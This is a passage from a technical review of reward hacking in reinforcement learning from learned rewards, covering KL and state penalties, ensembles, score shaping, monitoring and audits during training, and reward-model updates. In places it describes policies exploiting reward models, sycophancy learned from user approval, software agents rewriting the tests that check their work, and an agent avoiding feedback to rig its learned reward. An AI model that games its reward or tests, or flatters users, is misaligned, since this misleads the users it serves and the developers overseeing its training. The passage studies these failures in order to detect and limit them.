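The episode is evidence that a reward signal drawn from users' approval can make a widely used model more agreeable to users in ways that harm them, as the analysis by Shapira and colleagues would predict. Evaluations based on the same kind of approval are unlikely to reveal the problem. The episode did not test the effect of freezing the reward model, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison between a frozen reward model and one that kept learning. Updating the reward model on more feedback from the same buttons probably would not have fixed the problem, because that feedback would probably have carried the same preference for agreement.

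## Limiting exploitation while the reward model stays fixed

Developers who cannot correct a frozen reward model can still change how they use its scores to train the policy. They can keep the policy close to behaviour that the reward model scores accurately, lower scores that look unreliable, or compress the scale so that extreme scores matter less. Each method relies on an assumption about the reward model's errors and fails when that assumption is wrong.

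### Staying close to the reference policy

The usual restraint is the KL penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). A standard inequality shows what it achieves. With e again standing for the reward model's error (predicted minus true reward), for any policy π,

average e under π ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · log(average of exp(e/β) under π_ref)

The left side is the policy's predicted reward minus its true reward. The first term on the right is the penalty. The penalised score therefore exceeds the true reward by at most the second term, which depends only on β and the reference policy's behaviour.

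Suppose one response in a million has an error of 3 and all the others have none. With β = 1, the second term is about 0.00002, so the penalised score is almost a guarantee. With β = 0.1, the second term is 1.6, which may be more than the policy could gain.

A large KL weight β can stop over-optimisation but make the final policy worse. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters on small reward models and used a much larger model's score as the true reward. After they flipped 25% of the training labels, a single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2 to stop over-optimisation, which made the final policy noticeably worse. A moderate penalty can improve the policy. When Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, raised the weight from 0.01 to 0.1, predicted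 reward fell but a judge preferred the policy's responses more often.

Early stopping limits the same movement by ending training after a chosen number of steps. It is simple to implement, but developers without access to the true reward have to guess when to stop. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a paper on image generators, notes that stopping early can leave a policy under-trained and that KL penalties can slow the growth of true as well as predicted reward.

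Neither restraint helps if the failure is already common, as it was in the wrong-drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues.

### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where the second term of the inequality is infinite. This happens when e is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of e exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The average of exp(e/β) is then infinite for every β, so the inequality gives no guarantee, however strong the penalty is.

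If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy provably has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. One such policy raises the probability of scoring above a threshold t to c/t, while keeping relative probabilities unchanged among responses above t and among the rest. This adds at least about c to the average score, because a fraction c/t of responses now scores more than t. The table shows the KL divergence for c = 10 when the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) or e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

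| Threshold t | New probability above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in predicted reward requires almost no divergence from the reference policy as the threshold rises. The policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time, so its true reward hardly improves, but it occasionally produces an output with an enormous predicted reward.

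The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They are more worried about setups that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the predicted reward is large, a policy trained this way gains more from making its rare exploits more extreme than from improving its ordinary responses.

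The two reward models they tested looked light-tailed, though both were small by current standards. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were close to normally distributed. They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by about 0.02. A better search might find worse cases.

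Light tails are sufficient only if the errors are also independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under both conditions, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit. Errors that average zero at each level of quality are not enough, because their size can still depend on quality. For example, if the reward model scores excellent and terrible responses exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones, the highest scores belong almost entirely to middling responses. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence like this explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline even though reward models appear to have light tails.

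### Penalising unusual states

In a long task, a policy can drift far from normal conditions through actions that each look ordinary. Suppose the reference policy gives a patient the lower of two insulin doses half of the time, and the trained policy does so 55% of the time. The KL divergence per decision is only 0.005, but after 1,000 decisions the trained policy has given about 50 more low doses than the reference policy's average, a difference of more than three of the reference policy's standard deviations.

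Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalise the situations that the policy reaches. Writing d_π and d_ref for the shares of time that the trained and reference policies spend on each step, they maximise

average predicted reward − λ · √χ², where χ² = Σ d_π(s, a)²/d_ref(s, a) − 1

The χ² divergence grows faster than KL divergence when the policy visits states that are rare under the reference policy. If the policy takes a step 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does, the χ² average includes that step as 1,000, while the KL average includes it as 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000.

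The coefficient λ comes from a theorem. Let ρ be the correlation between predicted and true reward over the reference policy's steps, and σ the standard deviation of the predicted reward over those steps. If λ = σ√(1 − ρ²), any policy that scores higher than the reference policy on the penalised objective must also have a higher true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on actions alone can almost never give such a guarantee.

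The tests used simulators with a fixed, hand-written reward that omits or distorts part of the true one. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
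| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the glucose task, the penalty on states recovered most of the improvement that training on the true reward gives, while the penalty on actions recovered none. In the pandemic task, both penalties left the policy performing far below what was possible. These are best-case results because the best coefficient was chosen using the true reward.

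For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, penalising states is equivalent to penalising actions. The choice of divergence still made a small difference in this setting. True reward rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with χ² and to 16.81 with KL, and the KL runs varied by 0.27. The distinction between states and actions matters when a language model uses tools or holds a long conversation.

In practice, it is hard to estimate how much more often the policy visits a state than the reference policy does. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the two policies' steps, and its output gives the ratio. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the original method trained the discriminator too little, so policies still visited states that the reference policy never reached. More discriminator training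 greatly reduced such visits. The penalty also does little to discourage bad behavior copied from the reference policy, because it is almost zero in states that the reference policy often visits.

### Lowering scores on which models disagree

A penalty on distance treats all unfamiliar behaviour alike. An ensemble tries to separate unfamiliar behaviour that the reward model misjudges from unfamiliar behaviour that it judges well. Developers train several reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combine their scores r̂₁, …, r̂ₖ cautiously. Coste and colleagues compare two formulas with the plain mean:

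minimum score = min(r̂₁, …, r̂ₖ)

penalised mean = mean(r̂ᵢ) − λ · variance(r̂ᵢ)

Suppose five models score four attempts by the robot that has to put a cup on a shelf, and λ = 0.5.

| Attempt | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | 1.1, 1.3, 0.9, 1.2, 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.09 |
| Cup wedged against the shelf | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.61 |
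| Wrong cup on the shelf | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 |
| Better placement with an unfamiliar grip | 2.0, 0.5, 2.2, 0.6, 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.20 |

One model overrates the wedged cup so badly that the wedged cup's mean score is higher than that of a real success. Both cautious formulas rank the wedged cup last. Neither helps with the wrong cup, because all five models make the same mistake and so their scores agree. Caution can also undervalue good results. In the last row, the minimum ranks a real improvement below an ordinary success, while the variance penalty at this strength still ranks it above.

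Coste and colleagues found that five-member ensembles helped most when labels were noisy. When the reward model picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, all three ways of combining the members' scores raised final performance by up to about 75% over single models, although the plain mean still over-optimised. With PPO, a cautious ensemble and a KL weight of 0.01 stopped over-optimisation without a noticeable loss in performance, while a single model needed a weight 20 times as large. The variance between members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when a policy was trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when that variance was penalised. This suggests that training on the mean pushed the policy towards responses that some members overrated.

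These results used labels from a larger model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. Reward models built from the same language model made more similar errors than those built from different ones. When the reward models were used to pick the best of many summaries, the summaries chosen by ensembles built from different language models beat the initial policy's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for ensembles built from one language model and 85.3% for single reward models.

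Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some biases. Roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data used list format, but after training on one of these ensembles, a chatbot used it in about 50% of its answers. Summaries doubled in length, and a policy trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes as improvements.

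Adding members cannot remove such errors. If each member's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation c, the error of the average of K members has a variance of

c + (1 − c)/K

With c = 0.5, five members reduce the standard deviation from 1 to 0.77, and infinitely many would reduce it only to 0.71. Disagreement reveals only the part of the error that the members do not share. The ensemble removed failures in the two-room gridworld because its members mostly did not share the same false peaks.

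Reward models trained on comparisons have arbitrary zero points, so developers need to align them before taking the minimum score across models. Otherwise, the lowest score for a prompt may come from whichever model has the lowest zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Even with this term, taking the minimum generally did worse than their other ways of combining scores.

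Ensembles also need extra memory and computation, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticizes. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by attaching several output layers to one shared network, and it recommends using the minimum of their predicted rewards. However, members that share nearly all of their parameters probably share more of their errors than separate models do.

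### Changing the scale of the scores

A policy profits from extreme scores only if the training reward keeps rising with them. Fu and colleagues remove most of that profit by comparing each response with a reference response to the same prompt and passing the difference through a sigmoid:

training reward = σ(r̂(response) − r̂(reference response))

The sigmoid of the new response's score minus the reference response's score is, under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability that a person would prefer the new response. When this probability is the reward, raising the difference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. Subtracting the reference score matters because the policy starts out similar to the reference policy, so most differences begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

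They compared this with other methods by using PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter model with each method for one pass through the data. The table gives each trained policy's length-corrected win rate against the initial policy, as judged by another language model.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged scores | 0.1% |
| Clipping to one running standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
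| Standardising by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on a high reference score | 47.6% |
| Averaging the parameters of several reward models | 60.7% |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of centred scores | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits rise with the policy's scores, so higher scores still increase the reward. A fixed ceiling of 5 reduced exploitation. Saturation also makes early stopping easier. In these runs, the training reward levelled off while responses were still good, leaving a wide range of acceptable stopping points.

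Part of the sigmoid's benefit comes from stabilizing PPO's critic, separately from any effect on the reward model's mistakes. Very large rewards make it hard for the critic to estimate returns, and the resulting updates are erratic. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, and Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that a stable critic accounts for much of the gain. GRPO may also benefit less because it rescales rewards within each group, which enlarges the differences that the sigmoid had shrunk.

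A sigmoid can also flatten score differences that the policy could learn from. *SHIFT* (2026) trains a video generator on scores from classifiers. These scores were so far from zero that the sigmoid made almost all of them equal, and learning nearly stopped. The researchers returned to the raw scores and clipped the advantages instead, which limits the size of each update but keeps the ranking within a group. Centring the scores first, as Fu and colleagues do, might have avoided the problem.

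Bounding the reward prevents the free gains that Kwa and colleagues describe, but they point out that it can also distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter. For example, clipping can give a trading program the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Applying a sigmoid also can't correct a wrong ranking, because it never changes which of two responses scores higher.

### Rewarding randomness

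Entropy, written H(π), measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. Entropy-maximising algorithms add α · H(π) to the reward, which discourages the policy from putting all its probability on one high-scoring action. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this is equivalent to optimising for the worst reward function in a "robust set", which contains rewards that are not much lower than the predicted ones. The result extends their earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019).

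For a single choice among n actions, the guarantee has the same form as the one for KL penalties, with uniformly random behaviour in place of the reference policy:

average e under π ≤ α · (log n − H(π)) + α · log(average of exp(e/α) over all n actions)

If α = 1 and the reward model overrates one of four actions by 0.35 while scoring the other three correctly, the second term is 0.10. If it overrates that action by 3, the term is 1.75 for every such decision, and the guarantee is useless unless the rewards at stake are larger than that. A higher α tolerates larger errors, but only by making the policy more random.

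This tradeoff is reasonable for small errors in a control task but poor for language models, because random text is a useless reference for a model that has to write sentences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an entropy of about 1 per token, the first term is already close to 10 per token.

In experiments, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus did not reliably prevent over-optimisation. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained language models of three sizes to summarise posts, using an entropy bonus adjusted for length. At the learning rate that works well with a KL penalty, every model over-optimised, whatever the size of the bonus. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model trained stably, but it did just as well with no bonus. The model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised even at a twentieth of the rate and never improved on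 its starting point, while KL-penalised training stayed stable at the full rate. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that went wrong, so the bonus may have been rewarding the drift. Each setting was run only once, so the differences between model sizes are uncertain.

### Pessimism before and during training

Many policies first learn from stored data and then train on predicted rewards. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping the first stage conservative makes the second less safe, even though conservatism is meant to start the second stage close to behaviour covered by the reward model's training data.

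They trained a language model with 14 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation at three values of β, which sets how strongly the model is held near its reference policy. They then trained each version online on mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward and the share of correct answers as the true reward. To measure damage, they divided predicted and true reward by their starting values, subtracted the true ratio from the predicted one, and summed the positive differences over all training steps. Damage was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest. They propose that conservative training, with a high β, leaves a narrow range of responses on which the reward models disagree, and that online training then exploits these responses.

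The experiment gives little reason to believe this:

- The same β also set the strength of the penalty during online training, so the three runs differed in both stages. The results come without error bars, and three numbers fall into increasing order by chance one time in six.
- The difference between predicted and true reward was negative most of the time, which is the reverse of exploitation. At the lowest β it reached −3 million, which suggests that the calculation divided by a starting value near zero. Any later success would then count as a huge negative difference and add no damage, so the low figure for that run may be an artefact.
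- The proposed mechanism barely appears in the data. Entropy was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions before online training, and it rose slightly afterwards in the most conservative one. The paper states that a higher β lowers entropy, but the proof in its appendix arrives at the opposite.

The reward models disagreed slightly more about the conservative versions' responses, even though those responses were closer to the reward models' training data. This result deserves a follow-up. Testing the claim properly would take several runs per setting, the same online penalty in every run, and plain accuracy as the outcome.

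The case for pessimism during online training is better. Liu and colleagues start from the same assumption as Laidlaw's team, that predicted and true reward have a correlation ρ on the reference policy's steps. Rescale both so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there. The true reward is then

ρ · (predicted reward) + √(1 − ρ²) · (an unknown part uncorrelated with it)

They train the policy against the most damaging unknown part. If m is the policy's average predicted reward on the new scale, its true improvement over the reference policy is at least

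ρm − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²)

Suppose predicted and true reward have a correlation of ρ = 0.8 under the reference policy, and training raises the predicted reward by m = 0.45 standard deviations. If the trained policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy is 0.25, its true reward must have risen by at least 0.23 standard deviations. If the divergence is 1, the lower bound falls to −0.18, so the same predicted gain no longer guarantees an improvement.

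In tests on traffic and pandemic control, Liu and colleagues scored trained policies on 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions consistent with the assumed correlation, ρ. Their policies had higher and steadier averages than those of the earlier method, though the test somewhat favours their method because it is designed for such reward functions. Since ρ is unknown in practice, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen ρ ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The guarantee does not hold if the policy enters states that the reference policy never visits.

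The two results are about different kinds of caution. Starting conservatively does not limit where online training goes next, while a pessimistic objective applies at every update. The pessimistic objective works for the same reason as the decoder designed to underestimate inferior actions.

### Matching the remedy to the error

All of these methods use scores computed from the reward model's input, so they cannot recover information missing from that input. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes flawed evaluators that give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and software agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. In such cases, ensemble members give similar scores, and applying a sigmoid leaves equal scores equal. Fixing these cases requires a different input or a different reward, as when Luo and colleagues reset the scene and scored the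 new images.

| Error in the reward model | Most suitable remedy | Where the remedy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme scores for very rare behaviour | Bounded scores with a KL penalty | True rewards that are themselves extreme |
| False high scores that differ between models | Ensemble with a variance penalty or minimum | Errors that the members share |
| A bias in the labels that every model learns | New labels, or a correction for that bias | Biases that nobody has identified |
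| Small changes in action that lead to bad states | Penalty on the states visited | Poor estimates of how often the policy visits a state |
| Small errors spread over a few actions | Entropy bonus | Large errors, and language models generally |
| Large scores that destabilise the critic | Sigmoid of centred scores | Scores that start far from the centre |
| A common failure that scores as well as success | A corrected reward, such as the scene reset | Failures that the correction does not cover |
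| An outcome missing from the input | Another sensor or a direct test | Outcomes that nobody can measure |

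## Monitoring the run and deciding when to update the reward model

Any of these remedies can fail, so developers need measurements that can reveal exploitation during the run and a plan for responding to it.

### What to measure during training

The most informative measurement is an independent estimate of the true reward, plotted next to the predicted reward to show whether the two diverge. This estimate can come from people, from a program that tests the outcome, or from a second reward model not used in training. A second reward model costs the least, but it misses any trick that works on both models. For example, the invented refusals described earlier scored highly with both the small judge that supplied the rewards and the larger judge that graded the policy.

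Averages can also hide exploitation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, point out that mean scores fail to capture disagreements about the highest-scoring responses, which have more influence on training. They put the scores of both models on a common scale and compare the whole distributions, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

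MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are scores from one model, y and y′ are scores from the other, and k is large when two scores are close together. The result is zero if the two distributions match. In their experiments, the gap between the two means narrowed with each new reward model, but the discrepancy still rose once the policy had moved far from its starting point. Two models can also produce the same distribution while giving the high scores to different responses, which this measure would miss, so developers should also check whether the models rank individual responses alike.

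Most of the other useful signals cost little, because the training loop already produces the necessary data.

| Signal | Warning sign | Exploitation that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw predicted scores | Scores above the range in the reward model's training data, or returns that no real attempt could earn | Failures with ordinary scores, such as opening the wrong drawer |
| Ensemble disagreement on new rollouts | Variance well above its starting level | Errors that all members share |
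| Response length or episode duration | A steady drift, or attempts that start to end early | Tricks that take as long as real success |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | Faster growth than in earlier, healthy runs | Tricks that need only a small change in behaviour |
| Rates of named failures | A sustained rise | Failures that nobody has named |

Developers should record scores before any clipping, sigmoid or rescaling within groups, because those steps can hide a drift. If the reward model outputs a probability, even its raw scores can never exceed 1, so they can't show that the predicted reward is out of range. Checking the range works best when developers know what return is achievable. This check would have caught the problem with the simulated Ant, whose predicted return rose far above any possible true return.

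Ensemble disagreement is less useful when the training reward penalizes it, because low disagreement may then mean only that the policy has learned to avoid the penalty. Keeping one or two reward models out of the training reward gives a more independent measurement.

Length can change for harmless reasons. A robot that gets better at a task finishes sooner, and a harder set of questions may need longer answers. A change in length is still a reason to read some rollouts, especially when it is as large as the 73% cut in the length of mathematical solutions within 100 steps.

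In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues note that a sycophantic tone can raise a policy's reward while barely affecting the KL divergence. Tracking length and format helps with known exploits, but they consider it unsustainable to track one artefact after another. One method they describe, Evaluator Stress Tests, makes controlled changes to the policy's outputs during training, though someone still has to choose which changes to try. If removing the headers from a response lowers its score but leaves its content intact, the reward depends on headers, and developers can discover this before headers spread through the policy's outputs.

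### Auditing 100 claimed successes

These signals suggest when to look, but somebody has to check rollouts to find out whether the policy is really succeeding. Suppose people check 100 recent rollouts, chosen at random from those that the reward model called successes, and find 30 false. The estimated false share is 30%, with a 95% interval of

30% ± 1.96 · √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 30% ± 9 percentage points

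The true share is therefore probably between 21% and 39%. Checking 400 rollouts instead of 100 would halve the margin. The formula assumes that the rollouts are independent, so the real margin is wider if they all come from a few starting positions. The people checking should not see the predicted scores, and they need a view of the outcome that doesn't depend on the reward model's camera or log.

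The false share can barely change while false successes become much more common. In the wrong-drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues, both successes and wrong-object failures became more common. If a reward model had called exactly these two groups successes, false successes would have risen from 14% to 25% of all attempts, but the false share would have risen only from 45% to 48%, a change too small for an audit of 100 to detect. Developers should therefore multiply the false share by the share of all attempts that the reward model calls successes. With a false share of 30%, false successes make up 6% of all attempts if the model calls 20% of attempts successes, and 24% if it calls 80% successes.

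How often to repeat the audit depends on how fast a problem can grow. In the planted-bias experiments with language models, most features became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps once they began to spread. Auditing every 25 steps would let such a feature grow by about 10 points between checks, which is close to the margin of error. A 400-step run would then need 16 audits and 1,600 judgements. Robot runs can need fewer judgements. The wrong-drawer runs had 40 rounds of 126 rollouts, so auditing after every tenth round would require people to judge 400 rollouts, or 8% of the number used in training. An unexpected change in one of the signals that take less effort to collect is a reason to audit sooner.

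Developers can set a threshold for pausing training based on the audit. Suppose they tolerate a false share of 20% and pause when the whole 95% interval lies above it. With 100 rollouts, this means pausing at 29 or more false successes, so the 30 in the example trigger a pause. If the true share is exactly 20%, each audit has only a 2% chance of causing a needless pause, but the chance of at least one over 16 audits is about 28%. The rule is slow to catch moderate problems, since an audit triggers a pause only 62% of the time when the true share is 30%. In a more sensitive version, people check another 100 rollouts whenever they find 25 or more false successes. This extra check happens 89% of the time when the true share is 30%, and 13% of the time when it is 20%.

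An audit of 100 claimed successes can miss rare failures. A type of failure that makes up 1% of claimed successes has a 37% chance of not appearing in the audit. A small sample of claimed failures is also worth checking, because it can reveal good behaviour that the reward model underrates.

### New labels on the policy's current behaviour

After a pause, developers can keep the last saved policy that passed its audit and end training. If they want further improvement, they have to change the reward.

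The most direct change is to label the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds with a small language model. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better one in place of a person. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these choices, froze it, and trained the policy on its scores. Each round is therefore an ordinary run with a frozen reward model, and the updates happen between rounds.

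In the first round, true reward, as measured by the larger model, fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point if the policy had restarted from its original version. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, partly because this gave the fourth round 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 also did much better than the first one, which suggests that recent labels help even without more data. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

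Restarting every round from the original policy was the most reliable option. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the runs that had over-optimised most. Developers who find that a policy is exploiting the reward model should therefore go back to a policy from before the exploitation began, because a better reward model may not undo what the policy has learned.

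The experiment used small models and a labeller with none of the biases that people share. New labels from the same human raters would repeat any such biases.

The audit can supply some of the labels. Thirty false successes and 70 real ones form 2,100 pairs in which the better rollout is known, though these pairs contain much less information than 2,100 separate judgements. They are especially valuable because they include the mistakes the policy has been exploiting. Another common method, used in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, is to label the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most. This method would miss a mistake that every member makes.

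### Relabelling stored experience

Updating the reward model leaves outdated rewards in the replay buffer. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 stored transitions show a cup wedged against the shelf, each with a predicted reward of 1, and the new reward model correctly gives them 0. An algorithm that still trains on the stored rewards will keep learning that the wedged position is valuable. Its estimates of return will also mix two reward functions, which makes training unstable.

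*PEBBLE* (2021), which learns from comparisons while the policy trains, recalculates the predicted reward of every stored transition each time the reward model changes. This takes one pass of the reward model over the buffer and no new experience or labels. In PEBBLE, the policy first explores without a task reward so that the earliest comparisons show varied behaviour.

Later experiments in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* test the whole method with a program supplying the comparisons. The table gives the true return of the method's policies, averaged over training, as a fraction of the return of policies trained on the true reward.

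| Simulated task | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 21% | 74% |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 38% | 56% |
| Cheetah, running | 35% | 86% |

These figures do not isolate the effect of relabelling. Relabelling also can't correct an error by itself, since it only replaces the rewards on old data with the new reward model's predictions. The example of exploitation in *PEBBLE*, a simulated walker that used only one leg, came from a hand-written reward, so it is weak evidence about whether relabelling prevents exploitation of learned rewards.

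### Updates that need no new labels

Two recent methods update the reward model during training without collecting more judgements. Each relies on an assumption instead.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally for each token. An added attention layer extracts information from these numbers and combines it with the reward model's own summary of the response. The score initially depends entirely on that summary, but the summary's weight then falls, reaching one half midway through training unless its chosen minimum is higher.

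After each policy update, the method pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. It trains the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a term that spreads out the scores within each group of responses. Only the added layer and the final scoring layer change, so the updates take little compute. The table shows results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. A language model judges the responses, and the win rates are corrected for length.

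| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.9% |
| Frozen reward model | 28.4% |
| Updates to the scoring layer only | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

Responses were also about 8% shorter with R2M than with the frozen reward model. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The comparison with noise is good evidence that the hidden states contain useful information.

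One weakness of the method is that its labels come from the reward model's own scores. Suppose putting the wrong cup on the shelf scores 0.7 and putting the right one there scores 0.6. If these are the highest and lowest scores in the group, the update treats the wrong cup as the better result and widens the gap. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(0.1), or 0.475, close to the 0.5 it would apply if the scores were equal. Hidden states might help the reward model detect its mistake, but the labels would not correct it. Huang and colleagues compare the final policies by win rate and do not track an independent true reward as optimisation continues, so their results don't establish how well the method resists exploitation over a long run.

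The other method, *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang et al., 2025), assumes that the policy is worse than an expert. Its reward model learns from expert videos to estimate how far a task has progressed between a starting image and a goal image. An untrained policy soon reaches scenes that no expert video contains, where the estimates may be much too high. During policy training, the method therefore trains the reward model to predict 0.9 times its current estimate for the policy's own rollouts. It also keeps training the reward model on the expert videos, which keeps the scores for expert behaviour from falling.

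If the reward model fits its new target exactly each time and nothing else keeps the score high, ten such updates lower an estimate of 0.8 to 0.28. False high scores therefore fade without anyone having to find them. Ayalew and colleagues trained policies on six simulated robot tasks for 1.5 million steps, with five runs per task. Lowering the scores this way helped most on the door-opening and hammer tasks.

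On a simpler task, reaching for a target, the return declined later in training, and it declined less without the adjustment. The researchers suspect that the method was penalising behaviour that already closely resembled the expert's. One would expect this when the assumption stops being true, because the method lowers scores for the policy's successes as well as its failures. Audits could help by showing when the policy has become good enough to turn the adjustment off.

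### What an update costs

Updating the reward model takes work, most obviously to collect new labels. At one minute each, the 4,000 comparisons in four rounds of the language-model experiment would take a person about 67 hours, while checking 100 rollouts at one minute each would take less than two. Each new reward model also needs another check against the starting policy's failures before training resumes.

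Updating the reward model during training also changes the rewards the policy is learning from. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* reports that, with few comparisons, the score of the same stored transition varied less between updates if the reward model also learned to predict what would happen next in the environment, a task that needs no labels. With 50 comparisons, adding this task raised the walker's relative return from 21% to more than 60%. Steadier scores probably explain only part of the gain, because new policies also did better when trained on frozen copies of these reward models, whose scores don't change. With 500 or more comparisons, the difference in steadiness mostly disappeared.

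Updating the reward model also means that old and new scores are no longer directly comparable. Training on comparisons does not fix the zero point of a reward, so the curve of predicted reward can jump after an update even if the policy has not changed. Scoring a fixed set of reference rollouts with both models solves most of this problem. Suppose the old reward model gives the set a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the new one gives it a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1. A new score of 2.4 is one standard deviation above the mean, so it corresponds to 0.7 on the old scale. Any score threshold for counting an attempt as a success or ending it must also be converted to the new scale or chosen again. R2M makes comparison harder still, because it can give two policies different scores for the same response.

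### Rigged learning processes

When a reward model learns from the policy's rollouts, the policy's behaviour helps determine its future reward. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process riggable if an agent's choice of policy can change which reward function the process is expected to produce. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which is right. The child gets 10 points for banking if that is the right career, or 1 point for medicine if that is, and loses 1 point for asking the mother.

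| Choice | Score if banking is right | Score if medicine is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher in both columns. But the mother always recommends banking, the father always recommends medicine, and the child adopts whichever answer it hears as its reward function. Asking the mother therefore yields 9 points and asking the father yields 1. A child who maximises points asks the mother, accepting a guaranteed loss to get an easier goal. The blog post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* makes the same argument with an agent whose action sets its reward directly.

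An agent may also learn to avoid feedback about its reward. Armstrong and colleagues built a grid world in which both parents would recommend medicine. An agent that has not asked either parent gets the average of the two rewards. Their agent learned to avoid both parents and collect the banker's money, for a nominal score of 4.9. Under the reward that either parent would have confirmed, it scored −0.1.

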